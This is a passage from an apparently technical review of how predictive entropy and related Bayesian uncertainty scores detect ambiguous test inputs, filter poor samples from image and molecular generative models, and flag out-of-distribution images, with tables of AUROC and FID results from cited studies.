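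The surprise score's AUROC of 0.31 means it rated the ambiguous digit as more typical than the ordinary one in 69% of pairs. It detected clothing almost perfectly, so combining it with entropy could help distinguish ambiguous from invalid inputs. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) takes a similar approach to choosing which test images to examine first, and scores separately how easily an image could belong to another class and how unusual it is for its predicted class.

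For the clothing classifiers, some of the results reversed.

| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Surprise | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The autoencoder detected clothing perfectly when trained on digits, but detected digits no better than chance when trained on clothing. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to rebuild detailed images of clothing can also rebuild simple strokes. The entropy of an ensemble of 20 networks had an AUROC of only 0.66 on these digits, lower than the 0.74 of a single network.

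The AUROCs in the tables don't directly measure how well entropy separates ambiguous inputs from invalid ones, because each compares difficult images with ordinary ones. The invalid images were also real photographs of clothing or handwritten digits, not failed outputs of a generator. An autoencoder that rejects every picture of clothing may still accept a smear made from parts of digits, just as Riccio and Tonella's validators accepted Sinvad's meaningless ImageNet pictures.

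Weiss and colleagues' appendix gives the same average AUROCs for all four architectures, with only the standard deviations differing. This is probably a reporting error, because such different networks are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on every score and every test set. It is therefore unclear whether the ranking of the scores holds for each architecture.

### The effect of training on ambiguous images

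Weiss and colleagues trained the classifiers used for these AUROCs on both ordinary and AmbiGuess images so that the ambiguous test images would not be out-of-distribution. Any remaining uncertainty about those test images should then come mainly from their ambiguity.

With ambiguous images in the training set, average entropy on the ambiguous test digits was 1.22, and the classifiers' two most probable labels were the two intended digits in 95% of cases. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits were more confident about the ambiguous ones, with an average entropy of 0.73, but their top two labels were the intended pair in only 32% of cases. For one architecture, DenseNet, average entropy fell from 0.96 to 0.31 when the ambiguous images were left out of training.

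The AUROC of 0.96 therefore applies to classifiers trained on thousands of images from the same generator as the test images. The overlap that Pavlovic and colleagues found between the two sets may have raised the AUROC further. A user who checks the output of a new generator with a classifier trained only on real images shouldn't expect the same performance.

Weiss and colleagues warn that their findings on these two simple datasets may not carry over to harder data. A recent study suggests that ambiguity is harder to detect in real photographs. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared the entropy of eight classifiers with disagreement among people who had labelled the same images. A correlation of 1 would mean that entropy and human disagreement ranked the images identically. Depending on the classifier, the correlation was between 0.24 and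 0.35 on CIFAR-10 photographs and between 0.42 and 0.55 on pictures of facial expressions.

All eight classifiers chose the same label for 78% of the CIFAR-10 images on which people disagreed. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a single dissenting vote out of about 50 counted as disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi think the classifiers agreed because they were trained with one label per image, which gave them no information about ambiguity. They didn't test dropout or the entropy of an averaged prediction, and they didn't use generated images. But their explanation fits the AmbiGuess results, in which classifiers recognised ambiguity much better after training on ambiguous examples.

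### Interpreting a high score for one image

A high entropy score for a generated image means that the classifier's averaged prediction is spread over several labels, so its top label is unreliable. The score doesn't show whether the image is ambiguous, invalid, or a clear digit that is hard for the classifier. How likely each explanation is depends on what the generator tends to produce.

Suppose a generator makes 900 clear digits, 50 ambiguous ones and 50 invalid images. A threshold flags 5% of the clear digits, 80% of the ambiguous ones and 30% of the invalid images, rates roughly in line with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.80. It flags 45 clear digits, 40 ambiguous ones and 15 invalid images, so a flagged image has a 40% chance of being ambiguous. If a worse generator makes 10 ambiguous digits and 90 invalid images instead, the same threshold flags 45 clear digits, 8 ambiguous ones and 27 invalid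 images, and the chance falls to 10%. In both cases, the threshold misses 70% of the invalid images, so a low score doesn't show that an image is valid.

Human reviewers can tell whether a flagged image is ambiguous or invalid, but only if the question they answer separates the two. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) counts an image as ambiguous when reviewers are unsure whether it still shows its original class, and notes that a high count may mean the images are nonsense. Pavlovic and colleagues instead asked reviewers about each of the ten digits separately, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as possible answers. A reviewer who answers "yes" to both "1" and "7" marks the image as ambiguous, and one who answers "no" to all ten digits marks it as invalid.

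## Can entropy find the poor samples of a generative model?

Even a good generative model produces some poor images, and checking every image by eye is slow. Developers can use entropy to sort the images in two ways, which are easy to confuse. They can give each finished image to a classifier and compute the entropy of the predicted labels. Or they can put a posterior on the generator's weights, make the same image several times with different weights drawn from it, and compute the entropy of the results. The second method needs no labels, and its entropy is high when plausible changes to the weights alter the image.

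### The Inception Score

The best-known use of label entropy on generated images rates a whole generator instead of single images. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced this measure, the Inception Score. It uses Inception, a network that classifies photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. If p(y | x) is Inception's prediction for image x, and p(y) is the average prediction over all the generator's images, the score is

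IS = exp( E_x[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, point out that its logarithm is a mutual information:

log IS = H(p(y)) − E_x[ H(p(y | x)) ]

This has the same form as predictive entropy minus expected entropy, but it averages over images instead of posterior samples. The first term increases with the variety of the images. The second term relies on the assumption that a good image has a low-entropy label distribution.

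The score runs from 1 to 1,000. A generator that makes clear images of ten classes equally often scores 10, because the first term is log 10 and the second is zero. A generator scores 1 if it makes clear images of only one class, or if its images are all blurred and all get the same spread-out prediction.

### Low label entropy without a good image

Barratt and Sharma tested the assumption about labels by measuring the average entropy of Inception's predictions on three sets of images. It was 1.97 bits for real ImageNet photographs, 4.66 bits for real CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 bits for random pixels, out of a maximum of almost 10. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. One cause is that the two datasets have different labels. Inception has no single class for cats, for example, so it spreads a cat's probability over several breeds.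 A filter based on label entropy therefore needs a classifier whose labels fit the generator's images.

The score also depends on the classifier's weights. Three versions of Inception, with ImageNet accuracies between 75.6% and 77.7%, gave the same CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 11.2, 9.7 and 10.9. Differences that large could account for some of the improvement researchers had reported from one generator to another.

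A generator of poor samples can get the highest score even with the best possible classifier. Suppose the real data are numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one centred on −1 and the other on 1, and the label is the curve that a number came from. The best possible classifier becomes more certain as a number moves away from zero, so the highest score goes to a generator that produces only enormous positive and negative numbers, which look nothing like the data. A Bayesian classifier would not fix this, because the best classifier's probabilities are already correct.

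Barratt and Sharma built an image generator that exploits the same weakness. It takes the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of one chosen class, moving on to the next class for each new image. The results looked no more natural than the original GAN images but scored 900, when the best published scores were around 10. Starting from random noise gave 986. A program that replays training images would also do well, since the score doesn't measure whether images are new.

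### Filtering synthetic training data by label entropy

Generated images can also be used to train other networks, but poor or mislabelled images do harm. *Generating High Fidelity Synthetic Data via Coreset selection and Entropic Regularization* (2023) describes a generator that makes images for a requested label. Adding its images to the real training set tended to lower the classifier's accuracy, and a few of the images were badly drawn or showed the wrong class. The paper uses a single ordinary classifier to compute the label entropy of each generated image, and drops every image whose entropy exceeds a threshold. When the generated digits are sorted by entropy, those with high entropy look worse.

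*Selective Synthetic Augmentation with Quality Assurance* (2019) comes closer to predictive entropy. Its method runs GAN-generated microscope images of tissue through a network with Monte Carlo dropout, ranks them by entropy and keeps the half with the lowest entropy. A second filter then selects images by their distance from the centre of their class in the network's feature space. Both filters affect the accuracy of a classifier trained on the remaining images, so that accuracy can't show how much entropy contributed.

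*BigDatasetGAN* (2022) ranks generated images by an ordinary classifier's confidence to control the balance between quality and diversity. When it generates images during training, it omits filters that need more compute, such as an ensemble. The evidence for filtering training data by a Bayesian classifier's entropy is therefore limited.

Label entropy would also miss some defects even with the exact posterior. A picture of a five-legged dog still clearly shows a dog, so a good classifier should give it low entropy.

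### A posterior on the generator

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and denoising it over T steps. At step t, a network predicts the noise ε_t in the current image x_t, and the sampler subtracts part of that prediction. If the sampler is deterministic, the starting noise and the network's weights determine the final image. Drawing different weights from the posterior while keeping the same starting noise gives a different image. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, call the amount of variation between such images generative uncertainty and expect it to be high for poor images.

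Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, had already developed a method that tracks uncertainty pixel by pixel as the image forms. They fit a Laplace posterior to the last layer of the network, so that each predicted noise value has a variance as well as a mean. A denoising step has the form x_{t−1} = a·x_t − b·ε_t, where a and b are known constants. The variance of each pixel therefore changes according to

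Var(x_{t−1}) = a² Var(x_t) + b² Var(ε_t) − 2ab Cov(x_t, ε_t)

Some samplers also add fresh noise at each step, which adds its variance to the right-hand side. The starting noise is known, so the variance begins at zero. The covariance term is hard to compute because the predicted noise depends on the current image. Kou and colleagues estimate it by drawing ten versions of x_t and running the network on each. They do this only at some steps, which keeps the total time within twice that of ordinary generation. The sum of the final pixel variances is the image's score.

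Researchers test such scores by discarding the most uncertain images and comparing the rest with real photographs. Three measures are common, and all of them use features that a trained network extracts from the images:

- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones. Lower is better, and both poor quality and missing variety raise it.
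- Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space that real images occupy. It indicates quality.
- Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region that generated images occupy. It indicates diversity.

Kou and colleagues generated 60,000 ImageNet images with the diffusion model UViT and kept the 50,000 with the lowest uncertainty. Their FID was 6.81, compared with 7.24 for a random selection. Precision rose only from 69.8% to 70.5%, and recall barely changed.

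### Generative uncertainty step by step

Jazbec and colleagues use the same last-layer posterior but leave the denoising process alone. For each image, their method works as follows.

1. Draw random noise z and generate an image with the original weights. This is the image that the user will keep or discard.
2. Draw M new settings of the last layer's weights from the posterior. The main experiments use M = 5.
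3. Run the whole generation process again from the same z with each new setting, which gives M more images.
4. Convert every image into a list of features with the image encoder of CLIP.
5. Fit a Gaussian to the features. Its variance for feature j is v_j + σ², where v_j is the variance of that feature across the images and σ is a small constant, 0.001.
6. Compute the Gaussian's entropy, ½ Σ_j log(2πe(v_j + σ²)), and use it as the score.

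A feature that is identical in all the images contributes −5.49 to the sum, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes −3.18. Like any differential entropy, the total can be negative, but the method uses it only to rank images.

The fixed σ makes the expected entropy the same for every image, as in a regression with constant noise. Within the Gaussian approximation, the score therefore ranks images exactly as mutual information would. Jazbec and colleagues describe the score as measuring mainly epistemic uncertainty.

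### Keeping 10,000 images out of 12,000

Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest score. They also tried two scores that use no posterior. The realism score is higher for images close to a reference set of real photographs in feature space, and the rarity score is higher for images unlike that set. The results with UViT were as follows:

| Selection | FID | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
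|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.46 | 60.94 | 73.82 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.77 | 73.72 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.14 | 71.92 |
| Realism | 8.24 | 70.29 | 69.12 |
| Rarity | 8.37 | 67.21 | 67.76 |
| Generative uncertainty and realism | 7.60 | 68.33 | 69.75 |

Selecting images by generative uncertainty improved FID by 1.57 over random selection, while selecting them by BayesDiff improved it by 0.30. The images with the highest generative uncertainty had many visible defects, and it was often hard to tell what they showed.

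Generative uncertainty's advantage over realism depends on the generator. With an older diffusion model, ADM, realism reached an FID of 9.76 and generative uncertainty 10.14, compared with 11.31 for random selection. Adding the two rankings gave a lower FID than either alone for both generators. The scores are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of −0.27 on one set of images, so each finds some poor images that the other misses.

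A diffusion model can also estimate the likelihood of its own images, but keeping the 10,000 most likely ADM images gave an FID of 11.86, slightly worse than random selection. Likelihood tended to be higher for simple pictures with clean backgrounds.

The main drawback of generative uncertainty is that scoring an image takes five times as much computation as generating it. Generating an image normally takes 50 evaluations of the network, and scoring it requires five more images from the same noise, which take another 250. A lighter version generates one extra image in 25 steps and compares it with the original. With ADM, this version had an FID of 10.36, which keeps about four fifths of the improvement with a tenth of the extra computation.

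### Why pixel scores follow the background

The images that BayesDiff rated most uncertain tended to have cluttered backgrounds, and those it rated least uncertain had plain ones. Jazbec and colleagues found good images among the most uncertain and images with visible defects among the least uncertain. They attribute this to measuring variance in pixels, because two images can look almost identical and still differ greatly pixel by pixel.

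Suppose a background has black and white stripes one pixel wide, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. If half the posterior samples shift the stripes by one pixel, every background pixel is 0 in half the images and 1 in the other half. Each pixel's variance is then 0.25, the highest possible, although the images look the same. Shifting a plain grey sky changes nothing, so its pixels have zero variance. A deformed bird against a plain sky can therefore have a lower total variance than a perfect bird among leaves.

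To check this explanation, Jazbec and colleagues replaced the CLIP features in their own method with raw pixels. The score then tracked the background, as BayesDiff's did. CLIP features respond less to small shifts, but they restrict the method to natural images, and a defect that hardly changes them adds little to the score.

Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, reduce the influence of large plain backgrounds differently, by using as the score the average uncertainty over only the most uncertain tenth of the image's elements. Their method, UA-Flow, applies to flow matching models, in which a network predicts the velocity that carries noise towards an image. They train the network to predict a variance for the velocity too, so UA-Flow has no posterior over weights. They carry this variance through the generation steps much as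 BayesDiff does.

Han and colleagues adapted the other methods to flow matching and filtered ImageNet pictures. UA-Flow gave lower FID and higher precision than BayesDiff. Generative uncertainty gave an even lower FID, but scoring UA-Flow's output with CLIP features removed that advantage on ImageNet. Generating a 256-pixel image took 4.6 trillion operations on its own, and a total of 5.8 trillion with UA-Flow, 8.9 trillion with UA-Flow and CLIP, and 31.4 trillion with generative uncertainty.

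### Poor samples between clusters

CLIP features can't reveal a poor image if all the posterior samples produce it. This is a particular risk with a last-layer posterior, which leaves almost all the weights fixed. In UViT, the posterior covers about 18,000 of 500 million weights.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with points on a plane. A diffusion model trained on nine clusters in a square grid also produces some points in the gaps between clusters, where there are no training points. Both BayesDiff and a last-layer Laplace score gave these points low uncertainty, so filtering by either score kept many of them.

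With a posterior over only the last layer's weights, a model can have lower output variance in the empty gap between two clusters than at either cluster. The last layer multiplies the features φ from earlier layers by its weights, so its output has variance φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the covariance of those weights. Suppose the features are (1, 0) at one cluster and (0, 1) at the other, and the two weights are independent with variance 0.04 each. The output variance is then 0.04 at both clusters. If the earlier layers blend the features halfway between them, giving (0.5, 0.5), the variance there is only 0.02. Real networks may not blend features this evenly, but a last-layer posterior doesn't capture uncertainty about the features themselves.

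FLARE, an alternative from Gupta and colleagues, selects weights at random from all layers and calculates how uncertainty about them would change the output. It leaves out the random noise the sampler adds, which would be present even if the weights were known exactly. FLARE assigned high uncertainty to the points between clusters.

They also tested the three scores on synthetic time series. They trained a separate network to distinguish generated series from training data, then measured how far filtering moved its accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing. For example, a fall from 80% to 65% closes half the gap.

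| Data | BayesDiff | Last-layer Laplace | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped sine waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

The paper's text gives FLARE's result on damped sine waves as 76% instead of 85%, but FLARE is well ahead either way. The last-layer score beat BayesDiff on two of the three datasets, so restricting the posterior to the last layer did not make the score useless. On the third, filtering made the generated series easier to recognise. The datasets are all small and artificial, and the last-layer score did not use CLIP features, so these results don't contradict the improvement on ImageNet. But an average improvement in FID can't show whether a score misses a particular kind of poor sample.

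### Molecules and the role of the posterior

Chemical rules check sample quality more directly than FID does. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (Seij, Naesseth and colleagues, 2026) scores three-dimensional molecules generated by diffusion models. It fits a Laplace posterior to the final layers and measures how much the predicted noise varies across posterior samples, using only the last tenth of the denoising steps. It compares this score with molecular stability, which requires every atom to have a chemically allowed number of bonds.

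Seij and colleagues found that molecules with higher uncertainty tended to be less stable on QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules. For one of their models, the rank correlation between uncertainty and stability was −0.28, compared with −0.15 for a score based on the model's likelihood. Generating 20,000 molecules and keeping the 10,000 least uncertain raised molecular stability by about 10%, while the share of unique molecules fell by about 1%. On GEOM-Drugs, which contains larger, drug-like molecules, filtering did no better than random selection. They leave the reason for future work.

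They also tested whether the posterior mattered. They replaced the Laplace covariance, which they estimate from the training data, with random noise of equal size on every weight in those layers. The correlation with stability only weakened from −0.28 to −0.27. They conclude that the score behaves more like a measure of sensitivity to small weight changes than a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The score can still be useful for filtering, but the result weakens the argument that it works by detecting gaps in the training data. The same question applies to image scores that use a similar approximation.

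### When low uncertainty is the warning

Some scientific generators transform one image into another, for example by predicting how untreated cells would look after treatment with a drug. In *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Image Generation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty could identify unreliable predictions of this kind. Their generator adds random noise as it works, so the same input can produce different outputs even when the weights are fixed. They used Monte Carlo dropout to sample four sets of weights and generated four images with each set. The variance among images from the same set estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the four sets' average images estimates epistemic uncertainty.

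An average of K independent images keeps 1/K of their variance, so with only four images, a quarter of the aleatoric variance is added to the epistemic estimate. Wu and colleagues reduce this error by generating images in pairs, using random noise for one image and its exact negative for the other, so that the random deviations in each pair partly cancel.

They found that uncertainty often fell on unfamiliar inputs instead of rising. They suggest that the generator collapses towards overconfident predictions, so they treat low uncertainty as the warning. The table shows how well low uncertainty detected unreliable images, defined as those with a large prediction error. BBBC021 and JUMP are two collections of cell images.

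| Change in the inputs | AUROC, low epistemic | AUROC, low aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| BBBC021, new treatments and altered brightness | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| BBBC021, altered brightness | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| JUMP, new cell lines | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| JUMP, altered brightness | 0.89 | 0.31 |

Treating high epistemic uncertainty as the warning would have given AUROCs between 0.11 and 0.21, so the usual rule of discarding the most uncertain images would have kept many of the worst predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty did not change in a consistent direction. It was usually higher for the unreliable images in the test with an AUROC of 0.31. Wu and colleagues advise checking the direction again before using the scores on other kinds of data.

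### Does filtering remove poor samples or rare ones?

We can use precision to estimate what Jazbec and colleagues' filter removed. If the random selection is representative, about 7,310 of the 12,000 UViT images counted as realistic. After filtering, 6,414 of the remaining 10,000 did, so the 2,000 discarded images included about 900 realistic ones and 1,100 unrealistic ones. Random removal would have discarded about 1,220 and 780. The filter therefore removed more unrealistic images than random removal would have, but nearly half of the images it removed were realistic by this measure.

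The same calculation for the realism score gives about 280 realistic images and 1,720 unrealistic ones. The comparison favours the realism score, because it and precision both measure closeness to real images in a feature space. Neither is a human judgement of quality, and an unusual but well-made image can fail both.

Han and colleagues provide more direct evidence that uncertain images tend to be rare. They measured rarity only for images within the region that real images occupy, which excludes the clearest failures. Among the remaining 256-pixel ImageNet images, rarity had a rank correlation of 0.40 with generative uncertainty and 0.42 with UA-Flow's CLIP-based score. Filtering by either score would therefore tend to remove unusual images even when they resemble real ones.

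Part of the lost diversity comes from a change in the mix of classes. Jazbec and colleagues found that average uncertainty varied considerably between ImageNet classes, so a single threshold removes more images from some classes than from others. Suppose a generator makes 6,000 images each of two animals, and 1,800 of the 2,000 most uncertain images show the first animal. Removing those 2,000 leaves 4,200 images of the first animal and 5,800 of the second. Removing the most uncertain sixth of each class would keep the numbers equal, but it could still favour standard poses within each class, since the least uncertain images in their test mostly looked like textbook examples of their class.

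Whether the gain in precision is worth the loss in recall depends on how good the generator already is. Han and colleagues generated 100,000 images per dataset and removed between 10% and 50% of them. Precision rose and recall fell on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but FID improved only on ImageNet and got worse on CIFAR-10 as they removed more images. The CIFAR-10 generator had an FID of about 2 before filtering, compared with 23 for 256-pixel ImageNet, so it had few poor images to remove, and the loss of variety outweighed the gain in quality.

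Kou and colleagues found that groups of generated faces with higher uncertainty had lower precision and higher recall, as on ImageNet, but FID followed a different trend. They explain that nearly all the faces were good enough, so FID depended mainly on diversity. Filtering may therefore help less as generators improve.

The amount removed matters too. *One-Shot Synthesis of Images and Segmentation Masks* (2022) filtered synthetic training images by a distance between image features instead of entropy. Removing 5% or 10% left some images that harmed training, while removing 25% or 50% reduced diversity. An uncertainty score doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it ranks the images without giving a cutoff for the poor ones.

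## How well does predictive entropy detect out-of-distribution inputs in tests?

Most tests of OOD detection use real images from two datasets. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset and then run it on test images from both, counting images from the other dataset as OOD. If entropy is a good detector, it should be higher for the OOD images. Results range from almost perfect to little better than chance, depending heavily on which datasets are used.

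### The standard test

A typical test has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Mix test images from that dataset with images from another that has different classes, such as the house numbers in SVHN.
3. Compute the predictive entropy for every image.
4. Rank the images by entropy and calculate the AUROC, counting the OOD images as positive.

Many papers also report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95, but define it differently. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and report the share of familiar images it wrongly flags. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) sets the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images and reports the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts.

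The two definitions can give very different FPR95 values. Suppose 90% of familiar images have very low entropy, 10% have very high entropy, and every OOD image lies in between. Raina and Schmah's definition gives an FPR95 of 10%, while the other gives 100%. The AUROC is 0.9 in both cases. Someone deploying a classifier normally has to set the threshold using only familiar images, because nobody knows which OOD images will arrive.

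### Early results

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability of a single network, which *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). Predictive entropy needs several posterior samples, so it must beat this baseline to justify the extra computation.

Early tests of Bayesian networks and ensembles were encouraging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced deep ensembles, trained them on MNIST digits and found that entropy on pictures of letters rose as they added networks. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) then tested many methods on data shifted in steps away from the training distribution, and methods that average over several models performed comparatively well.

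Also in 2019, Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues showed in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty* how much familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap in entropy. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or SVHN, set an entropy threshold that accepted 95% of familiar validation images, and measured how many images from other datasets it rejected. The averaged predictions in the table come from a network whose random internal code was sampled 100 times, with 50 dropout passes.

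| Training data | OOD data | Rejected, single network | Rejected, averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 88% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 87% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 38% | 92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 18% | 48% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 19% | 95% |
| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 85% |

Averaging helped in every case, but more than half of the house-number images were still accepted as clothing. A good result for one pair of datasets also doesn't always hold when their roles are reversed. A single network trained on MNIST rejected 87% of SVHN images, while one trained on SVHN rejected only 19% of MNIST images.

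### The same posterior can give different entropies

Predictive entropy also depends on how a method turns its posterior into predictions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, demonstrated this with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights w\*. The exact calculation needs second derivatives of the network, which cost too much to compute, so researchers usually drop the most expensive term. Immer and colleagues showed that dropping it amounts to replacing the network with one that is linear in its weights:

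f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w\*) + J(x)(w − w\*)

Here J(x) contains the derivatives of the raw scores with respect to the weights at w\*. The Gaussian is a posterior for this simplified network, but researchers usually drew weights from it and put them into the original network. The two networks can behave very differently when the sampled weights are far from w\*.

Their one-dimensional example uses the raw score 5 tanh(wx + b) for a label that switches from 0 to 1 near x = 0. The data support only positive values of w, but the Gaussian is symmetric and also covers negative ones. Suppose w\* is 2 and b is 0. At x = 3, the raw score is 5.00 and the probability of label 1 is 0.993. For a sample with w = −1, the original network's score is −4.98, which reverses the prediction, but the linearised score is still 5.00. With enough such reversals, the averaged prediction is spread out even on familiar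 inputs.

The effect was large for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data and entropy as the score.

| Prediction method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 80.9% | 0.792 |
| Laplace samples in the original network | 21.7% | 0.689 |
| Laplace samples in the linearised network | 81.4% | 0.843 |

The original network with sampled weights was only 21.7% accurate on ten classes, so its low AUROC is weak evidence about entropy itself. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested with MNIST digits, the gap between the original and linearised versions was much smaller. The original network with sampled weights had an AUROC of 0.945 and the linearised one 0.955, both higher than the single network's 0.864.

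*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary deep ensembles with Bayesian ensembles, in which every member has its own approximate posterior. The best method for OOD detection depended on the dataset and the network. With 10 or 20 members, the Bayesian ensembles detected OOD inputs better than ordinary ones but made worse predictions on in-distribution inputs.

### Nine scores on small training sets

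Raina and Schmah compared Bayesian and conventional scores when training data are scarce. They expected a Bayesian network to have the greatest advantage here, because its prior can make up for some of the missing data. For MNIST, they trained a small network by variational inference on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 photographs and a larger network, with a prior centred on weights pretrained on ImageNet. Each Bayesian score used 500 posterior samples. Most tests used 5,000 familiar images and 5,000 OOD images.

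They tested five kinds of score, three of which use the raw scores, or logits, instead of the probabilities:

- Entropy is predictive entropy for the Bayesian network and the entropy of a single prediction for the conventional one.
- Mutual information is available only for the Bayesian network.
- The maximum logit is the largest raw score, and a low value suggests an OOD image.
- The neighbour distance measures how far an image's logits are from those of nearby training images.
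- The class-based neighbour distance adds the distance to the closest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. An image with logits equally close to several classes therefore looks more suspicious.

The Bayesian versions of the logit scores average the logits over the posterior samples before calculating anything else. The table shows the AUROCs after training on 5,000 MNIST digits. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and notMNIST contains letters in various fonts.

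| Score | Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | KMNIST | notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| Mutual information | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.929 |
| Maximum logit, single network | 0.834 | 0.592 | 0.829 | 0.790 |
| Maximum logit, Bayesian | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.929 |
| Neighbour distance, single network | 0.892 | 0.986 | 0.893 | 0.919 |
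| Neighbour distance, Bayesian | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.922 | 0.909 |
| Class-based distance, single network | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.906 |
| Class-based distance, Bayesian | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.957 | 0.944 |

The corresponding AUROCs for CIFAR-10 are below. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and Textures contains surfaces and patterns.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
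| Entropy, single network | 0.908 | 0.827 | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.911 | 0.834 | 0.934 | 0.969 |
| Mutual information | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.608 | 0.564 |
| Maximum logit, single network | 0.914 | 0.828 | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Maximum logit, Bayesian | 0.930 | 0.848 | 0.951 | 0.976 |
| Neighbour distance, single network | 0.825 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.845 |
| Neighbour distance, Bayesian | 0.838 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
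| Class-based distance, single network | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| Class-based distance, Bayesian | 0.922 | 0.842 | 0.921 | 0.950 |

Predictive entropy beat the single network's entropy on all eight OOD datasets, by 0.11 to 0.28 in the MNIST tests and by about 0.01 or less in the CIFAR-10 tests. Both CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have left the Bayesian treatment less to improve.

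The advantage was largest with the fewest training images. After training on only 500 digits, the conventional network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.145 on Omniglot, meaning its entropy was usually lower for Omniglot characters than for digits. The Bayesian network's predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.991. The Bayesian network also classified digits more accurately (92.6% against 84.2%), which may account for some of the difference. With 5,000 digits, the accuracies were closer, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but predictive entropy still had a much higher AUROC.

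Mutual information nearly matched predictive entropy on MNIST but did much worse on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior they used for CIFAR-10, since the MNIST network had a more flexible one. The architecture, the earlier training and the images also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison can't isolate the prior's effect.

### What the softmax discards

Raina and Schmah found that scores based on logits tended to beat predictive entropy and mutual information. They suggest that the softmax function removes useful information.

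The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a familiar digit has logits of 15, 5 and 5 for three labels, and a picture of a shoe has logits of 5, −5 and −5. Both inputs give the first label a probability of 0.9999 and have the same entropy. The maximum logit is 15 for the digit and 5 for the shoe, so a detector that flags inputs with a maximum logit below 10 would flag only the shoe.

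The maximum of the averaged logits also falls when posterior samples disagree. If two samples both give logits of 10 and 0, the maximum is 10. If one gives 10 and 0 and the other gives 0 and 10, the averaged logits are 5 and 5, so the maximum is 5. This score can therefore detect both low logits and conflicting predictions.

However, the advantage over entropy is modest. The Bayesian maximum logit had a mean AUROC of 0.964 across the four OOD datasets for MNIST, against 0.956 for predictive entropy. The figures for CIFAR-10 were 0.926 and 0.912. Predictive entropy was slightly better on KMNIST and notMNIST, and far better than the plain neighbour distance on Places365 and Textures.

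A conventional network's logits can also be less reliable than its probabilities. On three of the four OOD datasets for MNIST, the single network's maximum logit did worse than its entropy. This may be because the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits.

Raina and Schmah also compared the full distribution of logits across posterior samples, but this separated familiar from OOD images less well than the average logits did.

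### Near and far OOD images on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a larger benchmark that tests about 40 detection methods on the same data under the same rules. Its test images are divided into near OOD, which are harder to detect, and far OOD. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the near images come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

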